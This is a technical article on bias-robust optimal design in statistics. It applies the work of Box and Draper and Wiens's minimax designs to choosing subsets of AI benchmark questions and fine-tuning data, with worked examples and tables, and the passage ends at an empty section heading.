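# Bias-robust optimal design for selecting AI evaluation and training data

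## Choosing a subset when the model may be wrong

Optimal design is the branch of statistics concerned with which observations to take when there is time or money for only some of them. It starts from a formula linking an outcome to recorded variables and finds the points where measurements would determine that formula most precisely. Most of its methods assume that the formula is right, but bias-robust design, which Box and Draper began in 1959, chooses points on the assumption that it is partly wrong.

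People who build and test AI systems face this choice in two tasks. One is evaluation. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or jobs, and running an AI model on all of them can be expensive, especially for agents, which act in many steps. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) notes that a single item may involve a whole session of browsing, tool calls or work in a code repository. So evaluators run a subset and estimate the rest. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on this practice, splits it into two parts: a subset of items on which to collect outcomes, and a recovery rule that turns those outcomes, with any side information, into an estimate of the full result. The estimate should be within some tolerance of the full result and cost less to obtain.

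The other task is choosing training data for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the behaviour one wants. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a common form of the problem, in which one has a large mixed collection of examples and a small set that shows the desired capability, and looks for a compact subset of the collection that teaches it best. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) studies such choices in the usual way. It scores every training example, keeps between 1 and 75 percent of them, fine-tunes a model on that subset, and compares it with a model fine-tuned on a random subset of the same size.

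Both tasks have the same parts. The pool is the set of available items or examples. The target is the quantity or population of interest, which may be the pool itself or extend beyond it. A design is a rule or set of weights that determines which points in the pool to measure and how often. The working model is the simplified formula fitted to the selected data, and misspecification is the gap between that formula and the true relationship.

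### A straight line and its two ends

Take a pool of test questions, each with a recorded difficulty x that runs from −1 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. Let y be the mark, between 0 and 1, that an AI model earns on a question. An evaluator can afford k questions and adopts the simplest working model, a straight line:

y = β₀ + β₁x + ε

Here β₀ is the expected mark at difficulty zero, β₁ is the change in the expected mark per unit of difficulty, and ε is random noise with mean zero and the same variance σ² on every question. The model is linear because the expected mark is a sum of known quantities, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient. Adding a β₂x² term would keep the model linear, although its graph would be a curve. Least squares estimates the coefficients by choosing the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the marks and the line. The evaluator can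 then use the line to predict a mark for every untested question and average the predictions over the pool.

The precision of the two estimates depends on the difficulties of the chosen questions, and the evaluator can calculate it, up to the factor σ², before running any questions. The calculation uses the information matrix M. For a straight line, M has rows (k, Σx) and (Σx, Σx²), with every entry divided by σ² and the sums taken over the chosen questions. The inverse of M contains the variances of the two estimates and their covariance, so more information means less random error.

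A matrix has no single size, however, so statisticians have to choose one number to summarise it. D-optimality uses the determinant, and the design with the largest determinant gives the smallest joint confidence region for the coefficients if the model is right. *Modern Subsampling Methods for Large-Scale Least Squares Regression* (Li and Meng, 2021) lists two common alternatives. A-optimality minimises the sum of the variances, and E-optimality minimises the largest eigenvalue of the inverse matrix, which is the variance of the worst-determined combination of coefficients. For a straight line between −1 and 1, all three criteria give the same design.

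Multiplying out the determinant gives

det M = (k / σ⁴) × Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average difficulty of the chosen questions. Once k is fixed, then, all that counts is how far the chosen difficulties lie from their own average. That sum cannot exceed the sum of squared distances from the midpoint of the range, because the average is the point that makes such a sum smallest. And no question lies further from the midpoint than half the range. With R for the length of the range, it follows that

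det M ≤ k²R² / (4σ⁴)

The determinant reaches this ceiling only if every question sits at one end or the other and the average falls on the midpoint, which means half the questions at each end. Wang, Yang and Stufken (2017), in *Information-Based Optimal Subdata Selection for Big Data Linear Regression*, prove the general bound for any number of variables, of which this is the simplest case. Four questions are enough to see the size of the effect:

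| Difficulties of the four questions | Determinant (units of 1/σ⁴) | Variance of the slope (units of σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, 1, 1 | 16 | 0.25 |
| −1, 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 0.33 |
| −1, −⅓, ⅓, 1 | 8.9 | 0.45 |
| −0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.16 | 25 |

Spreading questions evenly, as in the third row, takes 1.8 times as many questions to estimate the slope as precisely as the two-ended design does. This is because an error in one measurement tilts the fitted line less when the measurements are farther apart.

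A real pool rarely has many questions at exactly the same extreme difficulty. Wang and colleagues therefore turn the result into a rule for datasets too large to analyse in full, such as a file of 123.5 million flight records. To select k points, the rule takes the k/(2p) points with the smallest values and the k/(2p) with the largest for each of p variables. It uses only the recorded variables, not the outcome. This matters because picking questions by the marks they produced would distort the noise, which least squares assumes averages zero.

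All of this is sound if the marks fall on a straight line, but the two-ended design cannot test whether they do. A straight line passes through any two average marks, so the data cannot show whether marks between the ends depart from it. The same problem arises with other polynomials. Bischoff and Miller (2006), in *Optimal designs which are efficient for lack of fit tests*, point out that the classical optimal designs for a polynomial use only as many distinct points as the polynomial has coefficients, so departures from the polynomial go undetected. They observe that practitioners who are unsure of their model spread their points over the whole region instead. Pesce and Riccomagno (2018), in *Large Datasets, Bias and Model Oriented Optimal Design of Experiments*, write that the selection rule of Wang and colleagues requires "full trust in the model".

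### Errors that share the name "bias"

Estimates miss for two broad reasons. Variance error comes from random noise and limited sample size, and it shrinks as more data come in. Bias error is systematic, and more data of the same kind do not remove it. Wiens (2025), in *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, splits the mean squared error of a fitted model along this line: the variance part carries a factor of one over the sample size, while the part due to model error, for a given misspecification and a given design, does not. But "bias" is a loose word, and it covers errors with quite different causes. Pesce and Riccomagno separate two of them in one equation:

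Y(x, z) = f(x)′θ + h(x)′ψ + g(z)′φ + ε

The term f(x)′θ is the working model, where x stands for the recorded variables. In the example, f(x) is (1, x) and θ is (β₀, β₁).

The term h(x)′ψ holds whatever the working model leaves out about recorded variables. Suppose the true average mark at difficulty x is 0.75 − 0.3x − 0.15x², so that the AI model scores well on middling questions and much worse on hard ones. The two-ended design finds marks of about 0.9 at the easy end and 0.3 at the hard end, and the line through them predicts 0.6 in the middle. If difficulties are spread evenly over the pool, the estimated average for the whole pool is also 0.6, but the true average is 0.7. Testing a thousand more questions at the ends would narrow the error bar around 0.6 without reducing the gap of 0.1. *Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (2023) recounts that Box and Draper studied this case, a straight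 line fitted when the truth has a quadratic term. This error is comparatively tractable because every question's difficulty is known, so a design can at least include some questions from the middle.

The z in the equation stands for confounders, which here are unrecorded variables that affect the outcome and are associated with the variable under study, so that their effects are mixed with its own. Pesce and Riccomagno have in mind influences that the analyst is unaware of or that would be too expensive to control. In AI testing, one example is contamination, where benchmark questions end up in a model's training data and inflate its scores. If easy questions have circulated on the web for longer than hard ones, the fitted slope combines the effect of difficulty with the effect of having seen the answer. Testing the model on the whole pool would not separate these effects, but it would give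 the correct average score for the pool as it stands, leaked questions included. The harm a confounder does therefore depends on whether one wants the pool average or an explanation of it. In both cases, the analyst cannot deliberately balance a subset on a variable that was not recorded.

The equation omits the remaining error, which lies in the pool of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two meanings of an accuracy figure. NIST's summary of it, *New Report*, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance across the broader universe of similar questions. The pool is the whole target when measuring benchmark accuracy, but only a sample of the target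 when measuring generalized accuracy, and that sample may be unrepresentative. For example, a benchmark with many paraphrases of one reasoning pattern gives that pattern extra weight in the final score (*Consistent and Distinctive*, 2026), and a subset that reproduces the full score perfectly will reproduce the extra weight too.

The same errors occur in training, in slightly different forms. Many selection rules score each example separately for relevance and take the highest-scoring ones, which treats the value of a subset as the sum of the values of its members. The omitted term is overlap between examples. Ten near-copies of an excellent example teach far less than ten times as much as one. Length might be a confounder if the good answers in the pool also tend to be long, so that the trained model learns long-windedness along with quality. And a pool of tidy textbook exercises differs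 from the messy requests a model will receive in use.

### Selection alone, and what goes beyond it

Selection alone means choosing which data to use without changing the fitted model, correcting the estimate or adding a new kind of measurement. In evaluation, the evaluator picks the questions and then takes a plain average or fits the original working model by ordinary least squares. In training, the developer picks the examples and then trains in the usual way. Measuring some points more often than others still counts as selection. Everything else has to stay fixed as well. Ling and colleagues say that full and reduced evaluations should use the same prompts, judges, decoding settings and agent software, because otherwise a change in the score may come from the procedure rather than the subset.

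Several remedies go further, and studies of data selection often combine them with it. The oldest is to weight each question by the inverse of its known selection probability, so the mark on a question that had a one-in-ten chance of entering the test counts ten times. In regression, the same weights multiply the squared errors. Li and Meng explain that when the probabilities are unequal, this weighting makes the estimate approach, in large samples, the line fitted to the whole pool. If that line is misleading, the weighted one will be too. Ling and colleagues warn that uneven weights also raise the variance. The method also needs every question to have had some chance of selection, so it can't correct for a rule that always takes the two ends and never the middle.

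An evaluator can also correct the estimate using a random sample. Suppose the evaluator uses records of earlier AI models to predict a score for every question in the pool, and the predictions average 0.70. If the evaluator then runs a random sample of the questions and finds that the predictions are 0.05 too high on average, the corrected estimate is 0.65. This estimate depends on the sample being fair, but doesn't require the predictions to be accurate.

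Fitting a richer model deals with misspecification more directly. Adding an x² term to the straight line would fix the example above, but only if the test includes questions of at least three different difficulties, so the choice of questions limits which models can be fitted. Chasiotis and Karlis (2023) address this in *Optimal subdata selection for linear model selection* by choosing data that help decide between models. Their simulations have seven variables and 127 candidate formulas. Keller and colleagues propose generalized linear mixed models, which are regressions that treat the difficulty of each question as a random draw from a distribution. These models need more assumptions than a plain average, but they also provide some ways to check those assumptions.

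When the pool itself is flawed, new data is needed. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports on a programme, announced in July 2026, that guards against contamination by testing AI models on original datasets that developers cannot access. For training, *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* adds a step that generates synthetic examples where the pool contains nothing suitable.

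These remedies take more resources than selection or need things that are often unavailable: known probabilities, records of earlier models, a better formula or fresh questions. Suppose an evaluator or developer can choose any subset of the pool but change nothing else. Can that choice keep bias error small when the working model is misspecified and confounders are present? The error may be in a capability score, in the rate at which an AI model fails safety tests, or in the behaviour that a model learns from its training data. The natural comparison is a simple random subset of the same size, which can be drawn without a working model.

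## Theory: bias from terms the model omits

Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, asked where to take measurements when a simple polynomial is used to approximate a more complicated function. They had in mind physical experiments, where the experimenter can freely set the input x, such as a temperature or a drug dose. They assumed the fitted polynomial is "always to some extent incorrect" and looked for the measurement points that would minimize the harm from this error.

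An experimenter usually cares about only part of the range that the equipment allows. Box and Draper call that part the region of interest, R, and the full range the operability region. If random noise were the only source of error, the best plan would be to ignore the boundary of R and place the measurements as far apart as the equipment permits. Box and Draper thought this plan went against common sense. A line that fits well over a narrow range of temperatures may fit badly over a wide one, and distant measurements can then make it less accurate within R. In the running example, measurements can't fall outside the range of difficulty in the pool of test questions, so all the points lie between −1 and 1, and R is that whole interval.

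### Variance, bias and the alias matrix

Let η(x) be the true average mark at difficulty x, and ŷ(x) the mark that the fitted line predicts there. Box and Draper choose the points to minimise

J = (k/σ²) × average over R of E[ŷ(x) − η(x)]²

where k is the number of questions and E is an average over repetitions of the random noise. The factor k/σ² expresses the error in units of the variance of a plain average of k marks. J then splits into two parts, J = V + B. V is the scatter of the predictions around their own long-run average. B is the squared distance between that long-run average and the truth. Both are averages over R, in the same units as J.

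To find B one has to know what the omitted term does to the fitted coefficients. Suppose the truth is β₀ + β₁x + β₂x² and the evaluator fits b₀ + b₁x. Put the fitted terms into a matrix X₁, with a row (1, x) for each question, and the omitted term into X₂, a single column of x² values. Write b for the two fitted coefficients and β for (β₀, β₁). Then

E(b) = β + Aβ₂, with A = (X₁′X₁)⁻¹X₁′X₂

A is called the alias matrix. Its entries are the intercept and slope that least squares would give if one fitted a line to the omitted term, x², at the chosen points, so they measure how much of x² would be mistaken for a constant and a slope. The matrix depends only on where the points lie, so an evaluator can compute it before running any questions. According to *Articles and Reports by George E.P. Box*, statisticians derived it to compare the biases of possible designs, and *Powerful Foldover Designs*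 (2025) still uses it for that purpose.

When the chosen difficulties average zero, let c be the average of their squares and m₃ the average of their cubes. The alias matrix then has two entries, c and m₃/c:

E(b₀) = β₀ + cβ₂

E(b₁) = β₁ + (m₃/c)β₂

In the earlier example, the true curve is 0.75 − 0.3x − 0.15x². With half the questions at each end, c is 1 and m₃ is 0. The fitted slope is right on average, but the intercept averages 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.6, which explains the wrong estimate in that example. A lopsided test biases the slope as well. If a third of the questions are at 1 and the rest are at −0.5, the average difficulty is still zero, but m₃/c is 0.5 and the fitted slope averages −0.375 instead of −0.3. On average, the fitted line then overstates how much the AI model's performance drops as difficulty increases.

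An evaluator can keep an omitted squared term from biasing the slope by including a question at difficulty −x for every question at difficulty x. Box and Draper extend this to many variables by constructing half of a design and repeating it with all the signs reversed, so that squares and pairwise products of the variables don't bias any slope. Sixteen runs are enough for eight variables.

### A line fitted to a curve

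Box and Draper show that m₃ = 0 minimises J whatever the curvature. With that settled, everything depends on c. The prediction at x has variance (σ²/k)(1 + x²/c), and x² averages ⅓ over the interval, so

V = 1 + 1/(3c)

The line misses the truth at x by β₂(c − x²) on average. Squaring this and averaging over the interval gives

B = a²(c² − 2c/3 + 1/5), where a = β₂√k/σ

The quantity a is the curvature relative to the sampling error. It grows with the square root of the number of questions, so curvature that is small compared with the sampling error in a short test can be the main source of error in a long one.

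When all the questions are at the ends, c = 1, V is 4/3 and B is 8a²/15. Moving the questions inward until c = ⅓ raises V to 2 and lowers B to 4a²/45. The total V + B is the same for both designs when a² = 1.5, and the two-ended design has the lower total when a² is smaller, the narrower design when it is larger.

In the example β₂ is −0.15. Let σ be 0.5, the largest standard deviation possible for a mark between 0 and 1. Then a² = 0.09k, and the tie comes at about 17 questions, or sooner if there is less noise. The typical error of the fitted line across the pool (the square root of the mean squared error) is then as follows:

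| Number of questions | Half at each end (c = 1) | Drawn in (c = ⅓) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.213 | 0.228 |
| 100 | 0.124 | 0.084 |
| 1,000 | 0.111 | 0.050 |
| No limit | 0.110 | 0.045 |

Going from 100 questions to 1,000 hardly improves the two-ended test, because most of its error at 100 is already bias.

The best c for a given curvature usually lies between these two values. Box and Draper report it as a spread, √c, which is the root mean square distance of the points from the centre:

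| Relative size of the two errors | Curvature a | Best spread √c |
|---|---|---|
| Variance four times bias | 1.82 | 0.72 |
| Variance and bias equal | 4.49 | 0.62 |
| Bias only | unlimited | 0.58 |

In the example, the first row corresponds to about 37 questions and the second to about 224. The two-ended design is best only when a² is at most ¼, which in the example means a test of no more than two questions.

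Box and Draper expected an experimenter would normally pick a region and a polynomial for which bias and variance contributed about equally to the error. The best spread is then 0.62, very close to the 0.58 that is best when noise is ignored. They concluded that if a designer had to ignore one kind of error, it might be better to ignore sampling variation. They admitted that their idea of a typical case was not very precise, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, since the best spread is only 0.72 even when variance is four times bias. *Response Surface Methodology* (Myers, Khuri and Carter, 1986), a review of the two decades after 1966, describes much of the specialised design work of the late 1960s and 1970s as influenced by this result.

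### Matching the moments of the region

The figure 0.58 is the square root of ⅓, and ⅓ is the average of x² over the interval from −1 to 1. This match follows from a general result that Box and Draper prove. Suppose one fits a polynomial of degree d₁ by least squares and the truth is a polynomial of higher degree d₂. Then B is as small as possible, whatever the omitted coefficients are, if the moments of the chosen points up to order d₁ + d₂ equal those of a uniform distribution over R. A moment is the average of a power of x, or of a product of powers when there are several variables. For a line fitted to a quadratic, the order is three, so the averages of x, x² and x³ should be 0, ⅓ and 0.

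The proof compares the alias matrix of the design with the alias matrix that would result from measuring the whole region evenly. It divides B into a part that no choice of points affects and a part that grows with the difference between the two matrices and can't be negative. Wiens (2015), in *Robustness of Design*, writes the straight-line case in a form that shows both parts:

c² − 2c/3 + 1/5 = (c − ⅓)² + 4/45

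Choosing the points can remove the squared term. It can't touch the 4/45.

Matching the moments is sufficient but not necessary, because only the alias matrices have to agree. Suppose a quarter of the questions have difficulty −0.58 and three quarters have difficulty 0.58. The average difficulty is wrong, yet least squares recovers the same line on average as it would with an equal split, because a line through two average marks does not depend on how many questions went into each average. Matching moments is still a convenient condition because one can check it from the list of chosen questions.

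The theorem holds for a region R of any shape, and Box and Draper mention unpublished work by C. L. Mallows that extends it to regions where some parts matter more than others. That extension matters for a benchmark, where many of the questions may be easy, because the design can then match the moments of the question pool as it is. But the result applies to polynomials in recorded variables, and the number of moments to match grows quickly with the number of variables. For a linear fit and a quadratic truth, there are three moments with one variable and 285 with ten.

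### Protecting a mean and protecting a curve

The leftover 4a²/45 remains because a straight line can't match a curve. In the example, a test with c = ⅓ produces, on average, the line 0.7 − 0.3x. This line predicts a success rate of 1.0 on the easiest questions, 0.7 in the middle and 0.4 on the hardest, where the true rates are 0.9, 0.75 and 0.3. An evaluator who uses it to estimate the success rate on the hardest questions will overstate that rate by a third, however many questions the test contains. Moving the questions shifts the error to another part of the range. The two-ended test, for example, gets both ends right but is 0.15 too low in the middle.

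The line 0.7 − 0.3x still gives the correct average over the pool, 0.7, because its errors are positive near the ends and negative in the middle, and they cancel over the whole interval. In general, the line's average over the interval is b₀, and the bias of that average is β₂(c − ⅓), so the quadratic term causes no bias when c = ⅓.

This protection does not reduce the precision of b₀. As long as the chosen difficulties average zero, b₀ is the plain average of the marks, and its variance is σ²/k whatever the value of c. V rises from 4/3 to 2 only because the slope is less certain, and the slope does not affect the average. Box and Draper's compromise between variance and bias is therefore needed only by people who want the curve. Someone who wants only the mean score can match the pool's averages of x and x² without losing precision or having to fit a line. (Survey statisticians reached the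 same idea separately and call such a sample balanced.) There are also fewer conditions to meet. A plain average is a polynomial fit of degree zero, so if the truth is quadratic, only the moments up to order two have to match. For ten variables, that makes 65 averages instead of 285.

This is selection alone in the strict sense, and it removes the bias completely, but the result covers only quadratic error in a recorded variable and a single estimate, the overall mean. Even when that mean is right, the estimated success rate for a particular group of items can be wrong.

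### Leaving room to find the error

Many designs have c = ⅓, and some of them are poor. A test with half its questions at −0.58 and half at 0.58 satisfies every condition so far but, like the two-ended test, it cannot reveal a curve. Box and Draper therefore add a second requirement, that the design should have a good chance of detecting an inadequate model.

The usual test for this adds up the squared gaps between the marks and the fitted line, and compares the sum with what noise alone would produce. When m₃ is zero, curvature raises the expected sum by a²(m₄ − c²), in units of σ², where m₄ is the average fourth power of the chosen difficulties. The table shows how this requirement interacts with bias in four designs. Its last column gives the error in the average mark per unit of the x⁴ coefficient if the truth also contains an x⁴ term.

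| Where the questions are | Error in the average mark (example) | Signal of misfit, m₄ − c² | Error per unit of an x⁴ term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at −1, half at 1 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Half at −0.58, half at 0.58 | 0 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Spread evenly | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| A sixth at −1, two thirds at 0, a sixth at 1 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

With c held at ⅓, the three-level test in the bottom row gives the strongest signal possible with points inside the interval. Box and Draper, who allowed points outside R, found that the signal is greatest with all but two of the measurements at the centre and one far out on each side. They did not recommend this design, because it is ideal only if the truth is exactly quadratic. A cubic term would call for m₄ = 1/5, the value for an even spread. They advised a fourth moment that is not small, but not so large that it introduces serious cubic bias, and let experimenters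 choose the exact value according to their "relative anxiety" about a weak signal and cubic bias.

Detecting the curve takes far more data than protecting against it. Under the example's assumptions, and with the noise level known, an 80 percent chance of detecting the curve at the 5 percent significance level requires about 390 questions at three levels of difficulty, or about 980 spread evenly. The same curve biases the two-ended average by 0.1, but a balanced test of 50 questions removes that bias even if no one has detected the curve.

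The noise level is rarely known in advance, and estimating it from the residuals of a fitted line mixes noise with misfit if the line is the wrong model. Repeated measurements at the same x avoid this problem. The variation among them gives an estimate of the noise called pure error, which *Powerful Foldover Designs* describes as unbiased whatever the true model is. For a benchmark, the repeats should be different questions of equal difficulty. Running one question many times measures how much the AI model's answers vary but misses the differences between questions, so it underestimates the noise.

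Box and Draper first selected designs for accuracy, then chose the one among them that was best at detecting misfit. Bischoff and Miller reverse the order. They first require a set level of efficiency at detecting misfit, then optimise the estimates among the designs that reach it. *Response surface designs for the detection of model inadequacy* (1975), a Virginia Polytechnic dissertation, chose designs directly for detection. These designs generally had much lower variance than minimum-bias designs and less bias than D-optimal ones, and they detected misfit better than either, so the aims conflict less than one might expect. *MOODE* (Koutra, Egorova and colleagues, 2024) presents software that multiplies measures of precision, detection and bias into one criterion. The user sets the weights and must also state how large the omitted terms are likely to be.

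### How much ignorance to assume

If the truth can be a polynomial of any degree, moment matching requires spreading the questions evenly over the region. Box and Draper derived this result, but thought it unrealistic for most relationships to assume that high powers matter as much as low ones. Real curves tend to be smooth, which puts more weight on the lower-order terms, so even spacing is not necessarily best unless the evaluator knows nothing about the curve. Success rates probably fall fairly smoothly as difficulty rises, at least if the difficulty scale is a good one. An evaluator who expects this might reasonably give up some of the even spread for a better chance of detecting a bend.

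Draper and Guttman (1992), in *Treating Bias as Variance for Experimental Design Purposes*, express partial ignorance as a probability distribution. They treat the omitted coefficients as random draws with mean zero and variance σ_β², and pass them through the alias matrix. The variance matrix of the fitted coefficients becomes

σ²(X′X)⁻¹ + σ_β²AA′

where X contains the fitted terms. Bias thus turns into one more source of variance, and the designer needs only a guess at the ratio of σ_β² to σ². For cases they regard as typical, the best points usually lie slightly inside the region. With two variables and four runs, for instance, they are about three quarters of the way from the centre to the edge.

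Their criterion, however, includes only the bias in the fitted coefficients and omits the error from fitting a line to a curve. For one variable, the best c under this criterion is (6kσ_β²/σ²)^(−1/3), which shrinks as the test gets longer. In the running example, with σ_β set to 0.15, it falls below ⅓ after 50 questions and reaches 0.12 at 1,000. A test with c that low concentrates on questions near the middle of the range and would estimate the average mark at about 0.73 instead of 0.7. The criterion suits estimating the mark at the centre of the range, for which the ideal alias is zero, but for the average over the pool the ideal alias is ⅓. A designer who simply tries to make the alias matrix small is therefore reducing bias in the mark at the centre rather than in the average.

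Other statisticians have objected to the priority Box and Draper gave to bias. According to Myers and colleagues, Jack Kiefer, a founder of the mathematical theory of optimal design, pointed in 1975 to examples where concern with bias had sacrificed precision. *Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators* (2021) argues that with a consistent estimator, in this case weighted least squares, bias is negligible compared with variance. That remedy changes the estimator as well as the points, but the fitted model is still a line even with perfect weights, so the 4/45 remains. Myers and colleagues also describe replacing least squares with estimators designed to minimise bias, which allows the points to be chosen for other purposes.

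The advice to draw the points inward also depends on the target lying inside the region. For predictions beyond it, Myers and colleagues report that the best points are on the perimeter when one fits a first-order model and wants to guard against second-order terms. An evaluator who wants to predict how an AI model will do on questions harder than any in the pool is also predicting beyond the region, so a subset that gives an unbiased pool average may be a poor basis for the forecast.

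A more basic limitation is that the bias criterion protects only against the form of error the designer has assumed. Three of the four designs in the table give exactly the right average when the true function is quadratic, but two of those three give the wrong average once it includes an x⁴ term. Minimax designs, which Wiens traces back to Box and Draper's work, consider a class of departures from the fitted model instead of a single assumed polynomial, and guard against the worst of them.

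## Theory: designing against the worst omitted term

A minimax design needs a limit on the size of the omitted term, because the worst case would otherwise be unbounded. In 1975, the statistician Peter Huber limited the total size of the term omitted from a straight-line model but not its shape, so he allowed for steps and isolated spikes as well as smooth bends. *I-robust and D-robust designs on a finite design space* (Wiens, 2018) develops the method for a finite set of candidate points, such as a pool of test questions.

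### A target line and a remainder

If the truth is not a straight line, "the true slope" means nothing until someone defines it. Wiens takes it from the line that one would fit with full knowledge of the pool. Let the pool have N questions, with true average marks η(xᵢ). The target coefficients θ₀ and θ₁ are the values that minimise

Σ [η(xᵢ) − θ₀ − θ₁xᵢ]²

where the sum runs over all N questions. The remainder r(xᵢ) is whatever the target line misses. Because that line already contains every constant and linear part of the truth, the remainder satisfies

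Σ r(xᵢ) = 0 and Σ xᵢ r(xᵢ) = 0

The remainder must be orthogonal to the fitted terms. Otherwise, one could move part of the line between the coefficients and the remainder, and no data could show where it belonged. In the running example, the curve 0.75 − 0.3x − 0.15x² splits into the target line 0.7 − 0.3x and the remainder 0.05 − 0.15x².

The limit on size is Σ r(xᵢ)² ≤ τ²/k, where k is the number of questions in the test and τ is a constant that the evaluator chooses. Wiens explains in his 2015 review that dividing by k makes bias shrink at the same rate as random error, so that neither dominates in large samples.

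### The worst-case loss

The loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true marks, summed over the pool. Like Box and Draper's J, it has a variance part and a bias part, but here the bias part has two terms. The first arises because the remainder r(x) shifts the average fitted line away from the target line, and the second because the target line itself differs from the truth by r(x). The cross-products vanish because the remainder has no linear part.

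VAR is the variance part in units of σ²/k. For a test whose difficulties average zero, it equals N + Σxᵢ²/c, where c is again the average square of the chosen difficulties and the sum covers the whole pool. MAXBIAS is the largest value that the two pieces of the bias part can reach together when Σr² = 1. Both grow with the square of the remainder, so at the limit they contribute τ²/k times MAXBIAS. The worst-case loss is therefore

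(σ² VAR + τ² MAXBIAS) / k = ((σ² + τ²) / k) × [(1 − v) VAR + v MAXBIAS]

with v = τ²/(σ² + τ²). The number v expresses how much the evaluator worries about the model relative to the noise. At v = 0 the evaluator trusts the line completely, and at v = 1 noise counts for nothing. A design that minimises the expression in square brackets is called I-robust. D-robust designs apply the same reasoning to the determinant of the coefficients' mean squared error matrix, and suit people who want the coefficients rather than the predictions.

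MAXBIAS is at least 1, because the target line's own squared error equals 1 by construction and the squared shift of the line can only add to it. The uniform design, which measures every question in the pool equally often, reaches this minimum. Wiens defined the target as the line that least squares gives on average when applied to the whole pool, so under this design the line does not shift, whatever the remainder looks like. For a straight line, no other design reaches this minimum. But on a finite pool, the uniform design requires running every question, so it does not select a smaller set.

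No design can change Σr², the squared remainder summed over the pool. This sum generalizes the 4/45 in Box and Draper's problem, the term that left a typical error of 0.045 per question in the example. Like the 4/45, it adds nothing to the error in the pool average.

### A pool of forty questions

Wiens illustrated the trade-off in December 2025 with a straight-line model on 40 evenly spaced points from −1 to 1. The two-ended design has a VAR of about 54 and a MAXBIAS of 20, compared with 80 and 1 for the uniform design. Dividing the VAR figures by 40 gives 1.35 and 2, close to the values of V that Box and Draper's formula gave for these two kinds of design.

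The figure of 20 comes from a remainder in which the true marks on the two end questions lie above the target line by the same amount, and those on the other 38 lie slightly below it. The two-ended test measures only the two questions whose marks lie above the line, so the whole fitted line moves up. When Σr² = 1, this shift adds 19 to the loss and the remainder adds 1.

With only these two designs to choose from, the two-ended one has the lower worst-case loss until v reaches about 0.58. The best design for most values of v lies somewhere between them, and Wiens finds it with an algorithm that adds one measurement at a time:

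1. Choose v and start with any small design that can determine the line, such as one question at each end.
2. Find the remainder that does the most damage to the current design. This is an eigenvector calculation on a matrix with as many rows as the model has coefficients, so it is fast.
3. For each question in the pool, calculate how much one more measurement there would reduce the worst-case loss.
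4. Add the question with the largest reduction, and return to step 2 until the proportions settle.
5. Multiply the proportions by k and round them all up. Then delete measurements one at a time, starting with the least useful, until k remain.

At the algorithm's first step from the two-ended design, with v = 0.5, another measurement at either end leaves the loss unchanged to a first approximation. To the same approximation, a measurement in the middle reduces the loss by 13/n, where n is the number of measurements taken so far, and one on the question next to an end reduces it by 19/n. The formula penalises a question for the weight it already carries, so the algorithm moves to neighbouring questions and builds clusters near the ends. Wiens's 2015 review describes a recurring pattern in which near-optimal robust designs spread the classical design's repeated measurements over nearby points.

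*I-robust and D-robust designs on a finite design space* proves that the loss converges as measurements accumulate, and that at some stages the design comes arbitrarily close to meeting a necessary condition for a minimum. It does not prove that the algorithm always finds the best design. In 2025 Wiens reported that a widely used alternative rounding method, efficient design apportionment, is often unstable for this problem and can raise the loss considerably. His example was a quadratic model with 14 measurements.

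### A limit on bias in place of v

Few evaluators will have a value of v in mind, but some could say how much bias they are willing to risk. The 2025 theorem shows that choosing v and setting a limit on bias lead to the same designs. The design that minimises the loss for a given v also has the least VAR among all designs with no more MAXBIAS, and the least MAXBIAS among all designs with no more VAR. The proof is by contradiction, since a design with the same MAXBIAS and less VAR would have a smaller weighted sum than the minimum. *Maximin Efficient Bounded Bias Designs* (Wiens, 2018) had sketched the half of this result that concerns a limit on bias.

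The evaluator can therefore adjust v until the design meets the limit. When the design must consist of whole measurements, the allocation jumps as v changes, so some limits can't be matched exactly. As a guide, Wiens suggests the "coefficient of maximum bias", the square root of MAXBIAS/VAR. For the pool of 40, this coefficient is 0.61 for the two-ended design and 0.11 for the uniform one. A target of one third gives v = 0.28.

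### Ten different questions

Laboratory experiments can measure the same point many times, but an evaluator usually wants different questions. Wiens's formula implies that for any k different questions with equal weight, MAXBIAS is at least N/k. It is therefore at least 4 for a test that uses a quarter of the pool and at least 10 for one that uses a tenth. The table compares four designs on the pool of 40. Its last column shows the error in the estimated pool average if the true curve is the one in the running example.

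| Design | VAR | MAXBIAS | Error in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the measurements on each end question | 54 | 20 | −0.10 |
| The five easiest and five hardest questions | 57 | 4 | −0.07 |
| Ten questions spread over the pool, with matching averages of x and x² | 80 | 4 | 0.00 |
| All 40 questions equally | 80 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, using ten different questions instead of two repeated ones cuts MAXBIAS by four fifths and raises VAR by only 6 percent.

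But the second row also shows a weakness in the criterion. The five easiest and five hardest questions are the best choice at every value of v, because no other set of ten different questions has a lower VAR or a lower MAXBIAS. The rule of Wang and colleagues would select the same subset, even though that rule assumes the model is right. When the truth is an ordinary smooth curve, the estimate of the pool average from this subset is off by 0.07, while the balanced subset in the third row gives the correct average.

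This is because Huber's limit applies equally to smooth and jagged remainders. The worst remainder for the second design is high at both ends and low in between, roughly like a bend. The worst remainder for the third design would require the true marks to jump up at exactly the ten chosen questions and drop at their neighbours. Both cases give a MAXBIAS of 4, but the first is much more believable if the difficulty scale is any good. An evaluator who expects a smooth relationship is better served by matching moments, as Box and Draper proposed, than by minimising this worst case.

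Some statisticians have bounded the remainder's size separately at every point instead of limiting its total size, but Wiens objected in a 2015 review that the resulting designs commonly place measurements at a few extreme points and leave the interior unexamined. Adewale and Wiens (2006) kept the limit on total size but minimised the average loss over all the remainders it allows, instead of the largest loss.

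### Placing the points at random

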